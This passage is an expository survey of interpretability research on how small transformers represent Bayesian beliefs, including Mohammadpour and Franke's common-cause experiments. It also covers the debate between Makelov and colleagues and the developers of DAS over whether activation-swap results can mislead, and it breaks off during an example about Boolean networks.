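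Besides finding beliefs that a network doesn't use, a linear probe can miss information that the network does use, as the regressions in this study show. A linear probe for the entropy of the exact answer reached an R² of only 0.40 in Mamba's last layer, although the entropy of Mamba's predictions was off by just 0.024 bits on average, so the layer must have held the information in a form that the probe couldn't read. Entropy is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so a linear probe can miss it even in a network that represents the probabilities well.

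### Beliefs about which task is running

A belief can also concern something that stays fixed for a whole sequence. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on rolls of biased dice. Each sequence came from one of a finite set of dice, and the network had to work out from the rolls which one it was. They write the activations at position t as approximately

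$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where μ is the average activation at that position, θ with the subscript k is a vector for the k-th die, and ν depends only on the latest roll. The weights β are not negative and add up to 1. If the network represents a Bayesian belief, each weight should approximate the posterior probability of its die.

This prediction is more demanding than a good linear fit. The vector for each die is the average activation on long sequences, where it is almost certain which die produced the sequence. Activations on shorter sequences must then be averages of these vectors, weighted by the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives each die. Yan and colleagues report that trained networks followed this pattern. They also prove that two further transformer layers could turn such activations into the right predictions. The proof shows that the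 representation is sufficient for prediction, but doesn't show that the network uses it that way.

The pattern did not extend to dice outside the training set. If training had included enough different dice, the network could often still predict the rolls of a new one. To do this, it used a second set of directions, nearly perpendicular to those for the familiar dice, that represented statistics of the sequence such as how often each face had come up. A regression on familiar dice alone would have missed this second method.

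Studies in this area have less often intervened on the beliefs themselves. Mohammadpour and Franke did so for a belief about a latent common cause, and they point out that earlier studies did not always include such checks.

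## Testing a Bayesian network with a latent common cause

To find out whether a transformer uses its belief, Mohammadpour and Franke chose a problem small enough to solve by hand, the earlier example of a common cause X with two effects. They call X the parent and its effects the children. Each child matches the parent with probability p. The network receives the three values as tokens in random order, so a token's position doesn't indicate its causal role. Until the parent's token appears, the parent is latent, and a good prediction depends on inferring its likely value from the children.

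### Three contexts and one withheld case

The data mix three Bayesian networks of this kind, called contexts, with p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each context has its own six tokens, one for each value of each variable, so a model can identify which tokens play the same role in different contexts only from the statistics of the sequences. A nineteenth token separates the triplets.

In one context, the researchers withheld the parent from training whenever it came after both children, by leaving its token out of the loss and stopping later positions from attending to it. The network still had to predict the parent after one child in that context, and after both children in the other two contexts. A network that stored a separate answer for each combination of tokens would have no answer for the withheld combinations.

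Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, 15 for each choice of which context contained the withheld case. Each transformer has two layers with one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 16 numbers, and 4,051 parameters. From each training run they kept the checkpoint whose outputs were closest to the exact Bayesian answers on a validation set, averaged over contexts. If the withheld cases counted towards that average, selecting checkpoints this way favoured networks that handle them well.

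### The exact answers

In the context with p = 0.8, each plus child adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the parent's log-odds, as before, so two plus children bring the log-odds to 2.77, a probability of 16/17. If the first child is plus, the probability that its sibling is also plus is a sum over the parent's two possible values, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Tokens so far | Log-odds that the parent is plus | Probability that the parent is plus | Probability that the remaining child is plus |
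|---|---|---|---|
| One plus child | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Two plus children | 2.77 | 0.94 | – |
| One plus child, one minus child | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Plus parent | – | – | 0.80 |
| Plus parent, one child of either value | – | – | 0.80 |

After one child token, the next token is equally likely to be the parent or the sibling. An ideal network therefore assigns probability 0.40 to the plus parent, 0.10 to the minus parent, 0.34 to the plus sibling and 0.16 to the minus sibling.

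The last two rows of the table have the same answer because a child gives no further information about its sibling once the parent is known. Consistent with this, changing the first child's value when the parent was known altered the trained networks' predictions by no more than their ordinary error. Reversing the order of two tokens also altered the predictions by no more than this error. Changing the parent's value moved 0.56 of the probability, averaged over contexts, from one value of the remaining child to the other. The exact figure is 0.60.

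In the withheld case, the networks' divergence from the exact answers was about ten times the average over all positions, though still far below that of a random baseline. They were especially good at predicting that a parent token would come next. Most of the error was in how they divided the probability between plus and minus.

### An average multiplied by a count

The networks reach these answers in three stages, starting with the token embeddings. After subtracting the mean of each context's six embeddings, Mohammadpour and Franke split what was left into

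$$\tilde e(V,*) = \alpha(V) + \beta(*) + \gamma(V,*).$$

Here α, the largest part, depends only on the variable, β depends only on its value (plus or minus), and γ is the remainder. The two values of a variable lie further apart in contexts with a higher p, where each child is stronger evidence. The same layout appeared in all three contexts, including the one with the withheld case.

The second stage is attention. The researchers copied the output of each attention layer from one run into another and measured how much the predictions changed. In each network, only one layer mattered, the first in 31 networks and the second in the other 14. That layer's attention weights depend on position, not on which tokens are present. At the second token of a triplet, each of the two tokens contributes between 0.54 and 0.57 of what it contributes alone, so the layer's output is roughly the average of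 their separate contributions.

Averaging two plus children gives plus, and averaging a plus and a minus gives 0. The belief coordinate z therefore has only three levels (1, 0 and −1), while the exact log-odds have five (2.77, 1.39, 0, −1.39 and −2.77). At this stage, z is the same after one plus child as after two.

Any standard attention layer has this difficulty, because its weights add up to one. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* for a one-layer transformer that counts the spaces in a text. Attention averages the vectors for the spaces with a vector for a boundary marker, so each additional space changes the result less. Normalisation then rescales the average to a fixed length, which cancels the average's denominator. The result points in the direction of A + nC, where A comes from the marker, C comes from a space, and n is the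 number of spaces, so its angle still encodes the count.

In the common-cause networks, normalisation also recovers the count, but the part that changes with the count is the variable part of the embeddings. The three vectors α for a context add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. If all three are about equally long, the variable part of the residual stream is half as long after two tokens as after one, while the belief part keeps its length after two agreeing children. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall scale σ, so the belief has more influence on the output as σ falls.

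In symbols, let h be the residual stream before the final normalisation, μ(h) its mean, g a learned weight for each coordinate, and w the difference between the output vectors of the two parent tokens. The parent's log-odds are

$$v(h) = \frac{\big\langle g\circ\big(h-\mu(h)\mathbf{1}\big),\,w\big\rangle}{\sigma(h)} + \text{constant}.$$

As an illustration, suppose the belief part has length 1 and the variable part, perpendicular to it, has length 10 after one child and 5 after two. The total length then falls from √101 ≈ 10.05 to √26 ≈ 5.10, so dividing by it makes the belief 1.97 times as strong after two children as after one. The log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.73, close to the exact 2.77. In the trained networks, normalisation produced most of the increase and the other components produced the rest.

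This mechanism makes a high-level model with two variables a better fit for a swap test than one in which each child adds to a running total of log-odds. The two-variable model gets the same total by multiplying the average direction of the evidence by the number of children and by ln 4. Suppose we align the running total with z and copy z from a run with two plus children into a run with one. The running-total model's log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.77, but the network's log-odds stay at 1.39 because z is 1 in both runs. Even with the two-variable model, an experimenter could not easily swap the number of children on its own, because the part of the residual stream that carries it also determines which variable comes next.

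### The shortfall in the withheld case

The belief coordinate after attention looked the same in the withheld case as in the contexts with full training. The log-odds were also correct after one child, but after two agreeing children they were less than twice the one-child value.

Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to the normalisation. From one child to two, σ² fell only 67% as much in the withheld case as in the other contexts. In the illustration above, the squared length falls by 75, from 101 to 26. With 67% of that drop, it would fall to about 51, and the belief would become 1.41 times as strong instead of 1.97 times. The log-odds would then be 1.96, giving a probability of 0.88 that the parent is plus, compared with the exact 0.94.

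The smaller drop came from many small differences in how the network's parts overlapped. The researchers wrote σ² as a sum of terms for the embeddings, the attention layers and the feedforward layers, and for the overlap between each pair. The parts were about the same size as in the other contexts but were aligned slightly differently. Training could correct the overlaps wherever the network had to predict the parent after two children, but not in the withheld case. The average therefore carried over to the new case almost perfectly, but the multiplication by the count carried over only in part.

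### Shifting the parent and the sibling together

The evidence about z so far comes from reading activations. To test whether the network uses z as a belief about the parent, the researchers ran what they call a joint dependency intervention. They added n units along the belief direction just after the relevant attention layer, let the rest of the network run, and recorded its predictions for both the parent and the sibling.

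Bayes' rule fixes how the two must move together. Let q be the probability that the parent is plus. The probability that the sibling is plus is then pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1). For any probability q with log-odds Λ, 2q − 1 equals tanh(Λ/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. So if the parent has log-odds Λ with the subscript X and the sibling has log-odds Λ with the subscript Y,

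$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_Y}{2}\right) = (2p-1)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_X}{2}\right).$$

With p = 0.8 and one child that is plus, the parent's log-odds are 1.39, and tanh(1.39/2) is 0.6. Multiplying by 2p − 1 = 0.6 gives 0.36. This matches the value from the sibling probability of 0.68, since 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36.

If each unit of z is worth exactly 1.39, the intervention should produce the following pairs of predictions after one plus child.

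| Units added | z after the change | Probability that the parent is plus | Probability that the sibling is plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Mohammadpour and Franke ran the test in all 135 combinations of network and context. Adding one unit moved the parent's log-odds by slightly less than the exact amount. The sibling's prediction followed the tanh relation closely across the range they tried, with the smallest error for p = 0.9. After two children, the same addition moved the parent's log-odds more, by almost exactly the factor by which σ had fallen. This was also true in the withheld case, where the factor was smaller.

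The agreement with σ is weaker evidence than the tanh relation. The network divides by σ in its last step before the output, so the effect of almost any small addition to the residual stream would grow by about the same factor, whether or not the added direction was related to beliefs. The agreement therefore confirms the account of the normalisation but provides little evidence about z.

### Why one prediction would not be enough

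Many directions in a network can raise the probability of a particular token, as the random-weights control in the price task showed. One such direction might raise the probability of a plus parent from 0.80 to 0.94. If it affected only the parent's tokens, the probability of a plus sibling would stay at 0.68, when it should rise to 0.76 by Bayes' rule. A direction that favoured plus tokens in general might add 1.39 to both log-odds. The sibling's probability would then rise to 0.89, although it can't exceed 0.80 even when the parent is certainly plus. Either direction would pass a test on the parent alone but fail a joint test of parent and sibling.

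However, the parent and the sibling are still two candidates for the same next token. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting problem in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes and replaced the belief they had read from the activations with a different one. The predictions moved towards those the new belief implies, while a random belief did not have this effect. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the intervention may have worked only through the part of the belief that determines the next token. When they changed the belief without changing the next-token probabilities, they could detect the change in later layers but could not establish whether it influenced predictions at later positions.

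In the common-cause networks, the changed belief can hardly reach later positions. Attention at the next token averages the tokens' vectors from scratch, as in the one-layer transformers that track hidden Markov processes, and the other attention layer contributes very little. The networks compute a new belief at each position instead of updating the old one. So the intervention can show that one coordinate sets both predictions in the right proportion, but not that the network carries a belief from one position to the next.

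Some values in the table are also stronger tests than others. Subtracting two units after a plus child almost reproduces the activations after a minus child, so any network that predicts well after each kind of child would give the right pair of answers. The values z = 0 and z = 2 are more informative because no single child produces them. Whether the tanh relation holds there depends on how the later parts of the network respond to a belief between or beyond those that occur at that position in training.

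In a similar experiment with mixtures of beliefs, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026, *Beliefs in Feedback*) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. They replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. This moved the transformer's prediction about 98% of the way from its original value to the exact prediction for the new pair of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions. They report that the method did not work for every process they tried, so success with one pair of agents does not show that transformers use such beliefs in general.

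### How far the result extends

Mohammadpour and Franke identified the belief direction by analysing the same 45 networks in which they then intervened. To match z with the Bayesian variable, they described both log-odds as proportional to z, with separate factors for the parent and the sibling in each context. These factors can compensate for some mismatch between z and the Bayesian variable. The tanh relation is a stricter test because p is known and the formula has no adjustable parameters. It would be stricter still with a control, such as a random direction of the same length, or if the direction were fitted on some inputs and tested on others.

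The proportional description can't be exactly right. After one plus child, doubling z would double the sibling's log-odds from 0.75 to 1.51, a probability of 0.82, which is above the limit of 0.80. To follow the tanh relation beyond the range of ordinary inputs, the network's response has to level off. The final normalisation may cause some of this levelling off, because a longer belief part also increases σ.

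The experiment's small scale is another limit. A network with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 19 tokens has little room for several mechanisms to operate side by side. The three contexts also have the same graph and differ only in p, so the withheld case requires only a fairly small generalisation. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models, but suggest that such models might generalise by giving similar embeddings to tokens with similar roles and approximating the Bayesian calculation.

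### Three graphs with the same data

Even a perfect score would not show that the network represents the parent as a common cause. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two causal graphs can produce exactly the same probability distributions if and only if they have the same links, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows into it from two others that are not linked to each other.

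The common-cause graph and the two chains that run from one child through X to the other all link X to each child and have no collider, so they can produce the same joint distribution. With p = 0.8, the common-cause graph gives three pluses a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. In the chain from Y₁ to X to Y₂, Y₁ is plus half of the time, X matches Y₁ with probability 0.8, and Y₂ matches X with probability 0.8, which also gives 0.32. The other seven combinations agree as well. Because the researchers shuffled the tokens, their order doesn't reveal the graph either, and a network trained on any of the three graphs would receive the same sequences with the same frequencies.

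The graphs do differ in what would happen if somebody set a variable by force.

| Graph | Force Y₁ to plus: probability of plus for X and Y₂ | Force X to plus: probability of plus for Y₁ and Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ ← X → Y₂ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Y₁ → X → Y₂ | 0.80 and 0.68 | 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Y₁ ← X ← Y₂ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.50 |

The training data contain no such interventions. The joint dependency intervention can't distinguish the graphs either, because it changes the network's belief about X, not X itself. The tanh relation follows from the joint distribution, which is the same for all three graphs. Mohammadpour and Franke accept that the experiment can't establish the direction of the arrows, though it supports the claim that the network infers X from its neighbours.

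The data do rule out one graph with the same links, in which both children cause X, making X a collider. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that a collider's two causes are independent until we learn the collider's value, and dependent afterwards. In that graph, one child would give no information about the other, so the right prediction for the sibling would be 0.50 instead of 0.68. In the common-cause data, the children are dependent until we learn the parent's value, and independent afterwards.

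Every triplet in the experiment eventually includes the parent, so the network is trained directly on the variable it has to infer. If the parent never appeared, the data would consist of pairs of children that agree 68% of the time. Averin and colleagues point out that a method assuming no hidden common causes would connect two such variables directly. A transformer could also predict one child from the other without any variable for X. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest, as a next step, studying causes that are never observed. The joint test would then need at least three children, because with two, only one prediction is left to check after the first.

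## Activation swaps that succeed through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a subspace found by a method such as DAS can have the predicted effect even when the network does not use that subspace to carry the variable on ordinary inputs. The swap itself can open a pathway to the output that the network does not normally use.

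### Copying a number through two idle units

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x from its input to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x) and have output weights of 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second is always zero, although it would affect the output if its value changed.

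The high-level model has one variable, a copy of x, so a swap should make the network return the source's number. The table shows the results with 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

| What the swap copies | Hidden values after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
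| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base and the source differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference that lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0), and adding it to the base's hidden values gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5. For any base x and source x′, the same steps give

$$h^{*} = \Big(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\Big),\qquad \text{output} = 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'.$$

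This direction therefore has an IIA of 100%, although it excludes the only unit that normally carries x to the output. Copying the first two units in full has no effect, because the second unit is zero in the source as well. Copying only the diagonal between them turns a difference in the first unit into a value of 2 in the second, a unit that is always zero on real inputs.

### Joining two directions

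The general recipe needs two perpendicular directions of length 1. Activations along u differ between the base and the source, but no later part of the network reads them. Activations along d could change the output, but they are the same for the base and the source. Makelov and colleagues call u disconnected and d dormant. If W is the matrix of output weights, then swapping along the combined direction gives

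$$v=\frac{u+d}{\sqrt2},\qquad W h^{*} = W h_b + \tfrac12\,\big(u\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,W d.$$

The difference along u determines the size of the change, and d determines its effect on the output. A swap along either direction alone would not change the output. An equal mix of the two gives the largest change, because for a swap direction at an angle α from u towards d, the factor of ½ becomes cos α sin α, which is highest at 45 degrees.

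Transformers have many disconnected directions in their MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues expect the other kind of direction to be common too. Suppose one part of the network writes a variable to the residual stream, a later part reads it, and an MLP lies between them. The MLP also reads the residual stream, so its activations vary with the variable even if it contributes nothing to the task. Its output weights can produce any direction in the residual stream, including the one that the later part reads. DAS is trained only to make the swap change the output correctly, so its objective doesn't discourage combining the two kinds of direction.

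To detect such a combination, the researchers split the learned direction into the part that the output weights map to zero and the remainder, then swap activations along the remainder alone. If the effect largely disappears, it depended on variation that the network can't normally use.

### Who received the book?

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does so. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this information to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found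 that it contributes almost nothing to the task.

The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the position, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. A swap should make GPT-2 answer "John". They measured how much it reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely. The test sentences used names and wording that were not in training.

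| What the swap copies | Reduction in log-odds | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping activations along the MLP direction cut the log-odds of the right name by nearly half. In a typical sentence, this lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Most of the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and copying the MLP's activations in full made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. The two parts of the direction had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the recipe predicts. Similarly, swapping activations in a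 100-dimensional subspace reduced the log-odds by 62%, but by only 17% once the researchers had separated out the disconnected parts.

The most persuasive check repeated the search on an MLP with random weights. The researchers kept the real MLP running and added to its output only the change that a swap caused in the random MLP. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. Random weights can't have learned to carry the position of a name, so the effect must come from where the MLP sits in the network.

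The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Here the researchers had to define "disconnected" more loosely, as whatever the three main name-copying heads can't read, because any direction at that point is visible to some later component. They also had independent evidence for this direction. Only the heads that write the position made contributions along it that varied with the order of the names. It was also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions). Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so a variable can't bypass a swap there the way it can bypass a swap in an MLP.

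### From Paris to Rome

The second experiment tested facts stored in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. For each of 40 pairs of facts, the researchers learned a direction in an MLP's activations that could be swapped to change one answer to the other, for example to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swaps along these directions often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction. Swapping all of the MLP's activations also hardly changed the answer.

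This result helps explain a finding about ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction of the MLP's activations. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention barely raised the probability of the new answer. An edit may therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway, so its success is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact, although the edit changes the model's output just as well whether or not it did.

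### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several of the developers of DAS disputed the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They agreed that such directions are common in MLPs but called this a simple fact about the geometry of distributed representations. Real inputs usually produce activations that vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so we should expect a learned direction to have a disconnected part even when it correctly identifies a variable.

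They supported this with the copying network, where Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the correct answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, a swap along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full change. The correct direction would therefore look like an illusion under the decomposition test.

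The 20% figure assumes that the remainder keeps its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the swap then gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this example it removes the loss entirely. The test also fails to catch the suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling, twice as much as the third unit, and all of its effect with rescaling. Because the output is a single number, every direction that affects it has a remainder along (0, 2, 1), and the test can't distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network, though for a different reason. In a real MLP, the output has hundreds of dimensions, so remainders can point in different directions and give the test more information.

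Wu and colleagues also objected to the experiments. They repeated the search on the name task and got similar results, an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of the sentences right and their own searches in Alpaca reached around 85%. They add that a reduction in log-odds can look impressive when little has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half but the answer stays the same.

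Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Several heads write the position and several others read it, so a single component may have a real influence but be unable to change the answer alone. Three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. The starting odds in their experiment were also far from even, so halving the log-odds was a substantial change. But a score of 4% would not have misled a researcher who relied on IIA.

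The main objection to the factual experiment is that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. The high-level model behind such a search consists only of the rule "return the source's answer", which is true of any network that answers both questions. DAS can also fit one pair of examples without finding anything that applies to others. Neither experiment, then, produced a direction that reached a high IIA on new inputs through an unused pathway. The two experiments show that the mechanism operates in real language models, but not how often it would mislead a researcher who trains DAS on many examples and tests it on new ones.

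### Unused, or cancelling out?

The two groups also disagree about what counts as "unused". We can describe the first two hidden units of the copying network by their sum and their difference instead. Both of these vary with x, and their contributions to the output are x and −x. The network then computes

$$x - x + x = x.$$

A swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces only the first x, so with the same base and source it gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the direction carries x on every input, but another direction cancels its effect. A different rotation makes it the only direction that carries x to the output, while one of the other two is disconnected and the other dormant. Both papers point this out. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that several alignments can be correct for one network and that swaps alone can't single one out.

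Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is arbitrary in the copying network, but they don't think it is arbitrary in a transformer. Making the MLP's direction look like the normal route for the position would require mixing the MLP's activations with the residual stream's. They think this would give worse explanations, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating parts contains strong signals that happen to cancel almost exactly.

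The random-weights result favours their view of the name task, since cancellation that appears even in random weights is not evidence of anything the MLP has learned. But it doesn't settle whether individual units and components are always the right parts to use in an explanation. In the copying network, a swap along either direction has the predicted effect, but saying that the network normally sends x through one of them requires a further assumption about how to divide the network into parts.

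### Activations that no input produces

The swap that gives (3, 2, 1) also creates hidden values that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common. They compared natural activations with those produced by three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS on the price task. With each method, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than sets of natural activations differed from each other.

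They also proved that swapping coordinates must sometimes produce activations that don't occur naturally, unless the natural activations already include every combination of the coordinates' values. For example, suppose the natural activations are points on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

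A swap can be harmless even if it moves activations outside their natural range. In the copying network, even swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), although an input of 5 would produce (5, 0, 5). The two differ only in the first unit, which has no effect on the output. Such a swap can also be harmless if it changes only the size of a coordinate and later layers respond only to its sign.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a swap is harmful depends on the claim being made. The suspect swap's (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4). This difference also leaves the output unchanged, because the contributions of the last two units cancel. The swap is therefore harmless to a claim about the layer's output as a whole, but it would mislead anyone who used it to identify which unit normally carries x.

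They built a small classifier to show how an intervention can activate a unit that is silent on all natural inputs. It receives four values and has three hidden units, each of which replaces negative results with zero. If the units' sum is positive, the answer is class A. The network has two natural inputs from each class. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input from class B. The third hidden unit computes

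$$\max(0,\ a_1+a_2-a_3-a_4).$$

The unit's value is zero for the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) and for the other three natural inputs. After the intervention, the input is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and the unit's value is 0.5. The other two units are zero, so this unit alone changes the answer to A, even though it plays no part in recognising natural class A inputs. The same intervention on the other class B input also changes the answer, but through a unit that one of the natural class A inputs activates too. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both interventions as successes and not see that only one of them used a unit that natural inputs activate.

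As further evidence, Grant and colleagues moved the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A inputs, and the classifier's output was no longer A. This check is less clear than it sounds because the nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is exactly halfway between the two class A inputs, and the classifier doesn't assign that point to class A either. In this example, the set of active hidden units is better evidence.

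Unnatural activations can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the classifier, another part of the network adds a signal favouring a third class, C. The altered class B input is still classified as A when this signal is 0.5, but it is classified as C when the signal is 0.9, although no natural input would be. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations from the natural range.

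### Keeping the swap close to natural activations

Their proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that trains the alignment. For each swap, the researcher collects natural inputs on which the high-level model's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. If h̄ is the average of the network's activations on those inputs, and h* is the activation vector after the swap, the new loss is

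$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \varepsilon\Big(\tfrac12\,\|h^{*}-\bar h\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h^{*},\bar h)\Big),$$

where ε sets the strength of the penalty and the cosine measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way. On the price task, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA.

A second version compares only the parts of the two vectors that lie in the subspaces for the variables, and it can replace the ordinary DAS loss. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial activations with ten classes arranged in a grid. It reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. When they trained alignments on some of the classes and tested them on the rest, the second version did better than ordinary DAS. Alignments that produced swapped vectors further from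 the natural range during training tended to score lower on the new classes.

The choice between the versions matters in the copying network. Under the first, the best direction would be (1, 0, 1)/√2, since swapping along it turns the base's activations into exactly (5, 0, 5). The first version would penalise the suspect direction, because swapping along that gives (3, 2, 1), which is far from (5, 0, 5). The second version would not penalise the suspect direction at all, because it compares only the value along the chosen direction, and a swap always sets that value to the source's.

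In the name task, the first version would probably have weakened the misleading result in the MLP. Copying all of the MLP's activations from another sentence, which gives it naturally occurring values, never produced the predicted answer. But Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance only lowers the risk of a hidden pathway. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, so it would penalize the swap of the third unit in the copying network too.

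## Several algorithms aligned with one small Boolean network

In the copying network, more than one alignment passes every swap, so we can't tell from the score alone which one describes the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common such ties are. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are truth values, and kept the networks small enough for a computer to list and test most of the candidate explanations.

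### Two ways to search

Researchers can begin with the network or with the algorithm. In the first strategy, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", they look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right answers when everything else is deleted. They then interpret the circuit by finding a threshold for each neuron that turns its activations into true and false, so that its value is the output of a logic gate applied to the values of the neurons before it.

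The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a high-level model and searches the network for an alignment, as in the tests of BERT and Alpaca. In the Boolean networks, an alignment passed only if its IIA was 100% for every variable.

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Using the first strategy, the researchers found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. For the second, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each.

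### What the counts contain

The full listings for a second XOR network show that these numbers overstate how much the explanations disagree. That network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Both neurons in the circuit's first layer have high activation if A and B are both false, medium if one is true, and low if both are true. A neuron computes "not both" with a threshold between low and medium, and "neither" with a threshold between medium and high. Half of the 24 interpretations assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, and the other half do the reverse.

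A swap could decide between them. Suppose one input is true in the base and neither is true in the source, and we copy the first neuron's activation from the source into the base. If that neuron stands for "not both", its value is true in both cases, so the output should stay true. If it stands for "neither", its value changes from false to true, so the output should become false. The network can do only one of these, but the first strategy accepts both interpretations because it never makes the swap. Some of the other interpretations differ only in what a gate would return if "neither" and "both" were true at once, a combination no input can produce.

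Under the second, stricter strategy, only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed in this network, with 12 alignments in total. The first formula is "at least one, and not both". The second is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same neurons with true and false exchanged. The other two compute XOR and then check again that at least one input is true, and they too differ only by exchanging true and false. The main difference among the alignments is location, since "at least one" passes in either of two neurons.

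### Two decompositions of XOR

Algorithms that differ more than this can also pass in the same network. Consider one with four hidden units:

$$h_1 = A+B,\quad h_2 = A+B,\quad h_3 = A \wedge \neg B,\quad h_4 = B \wedge \neg A.$$

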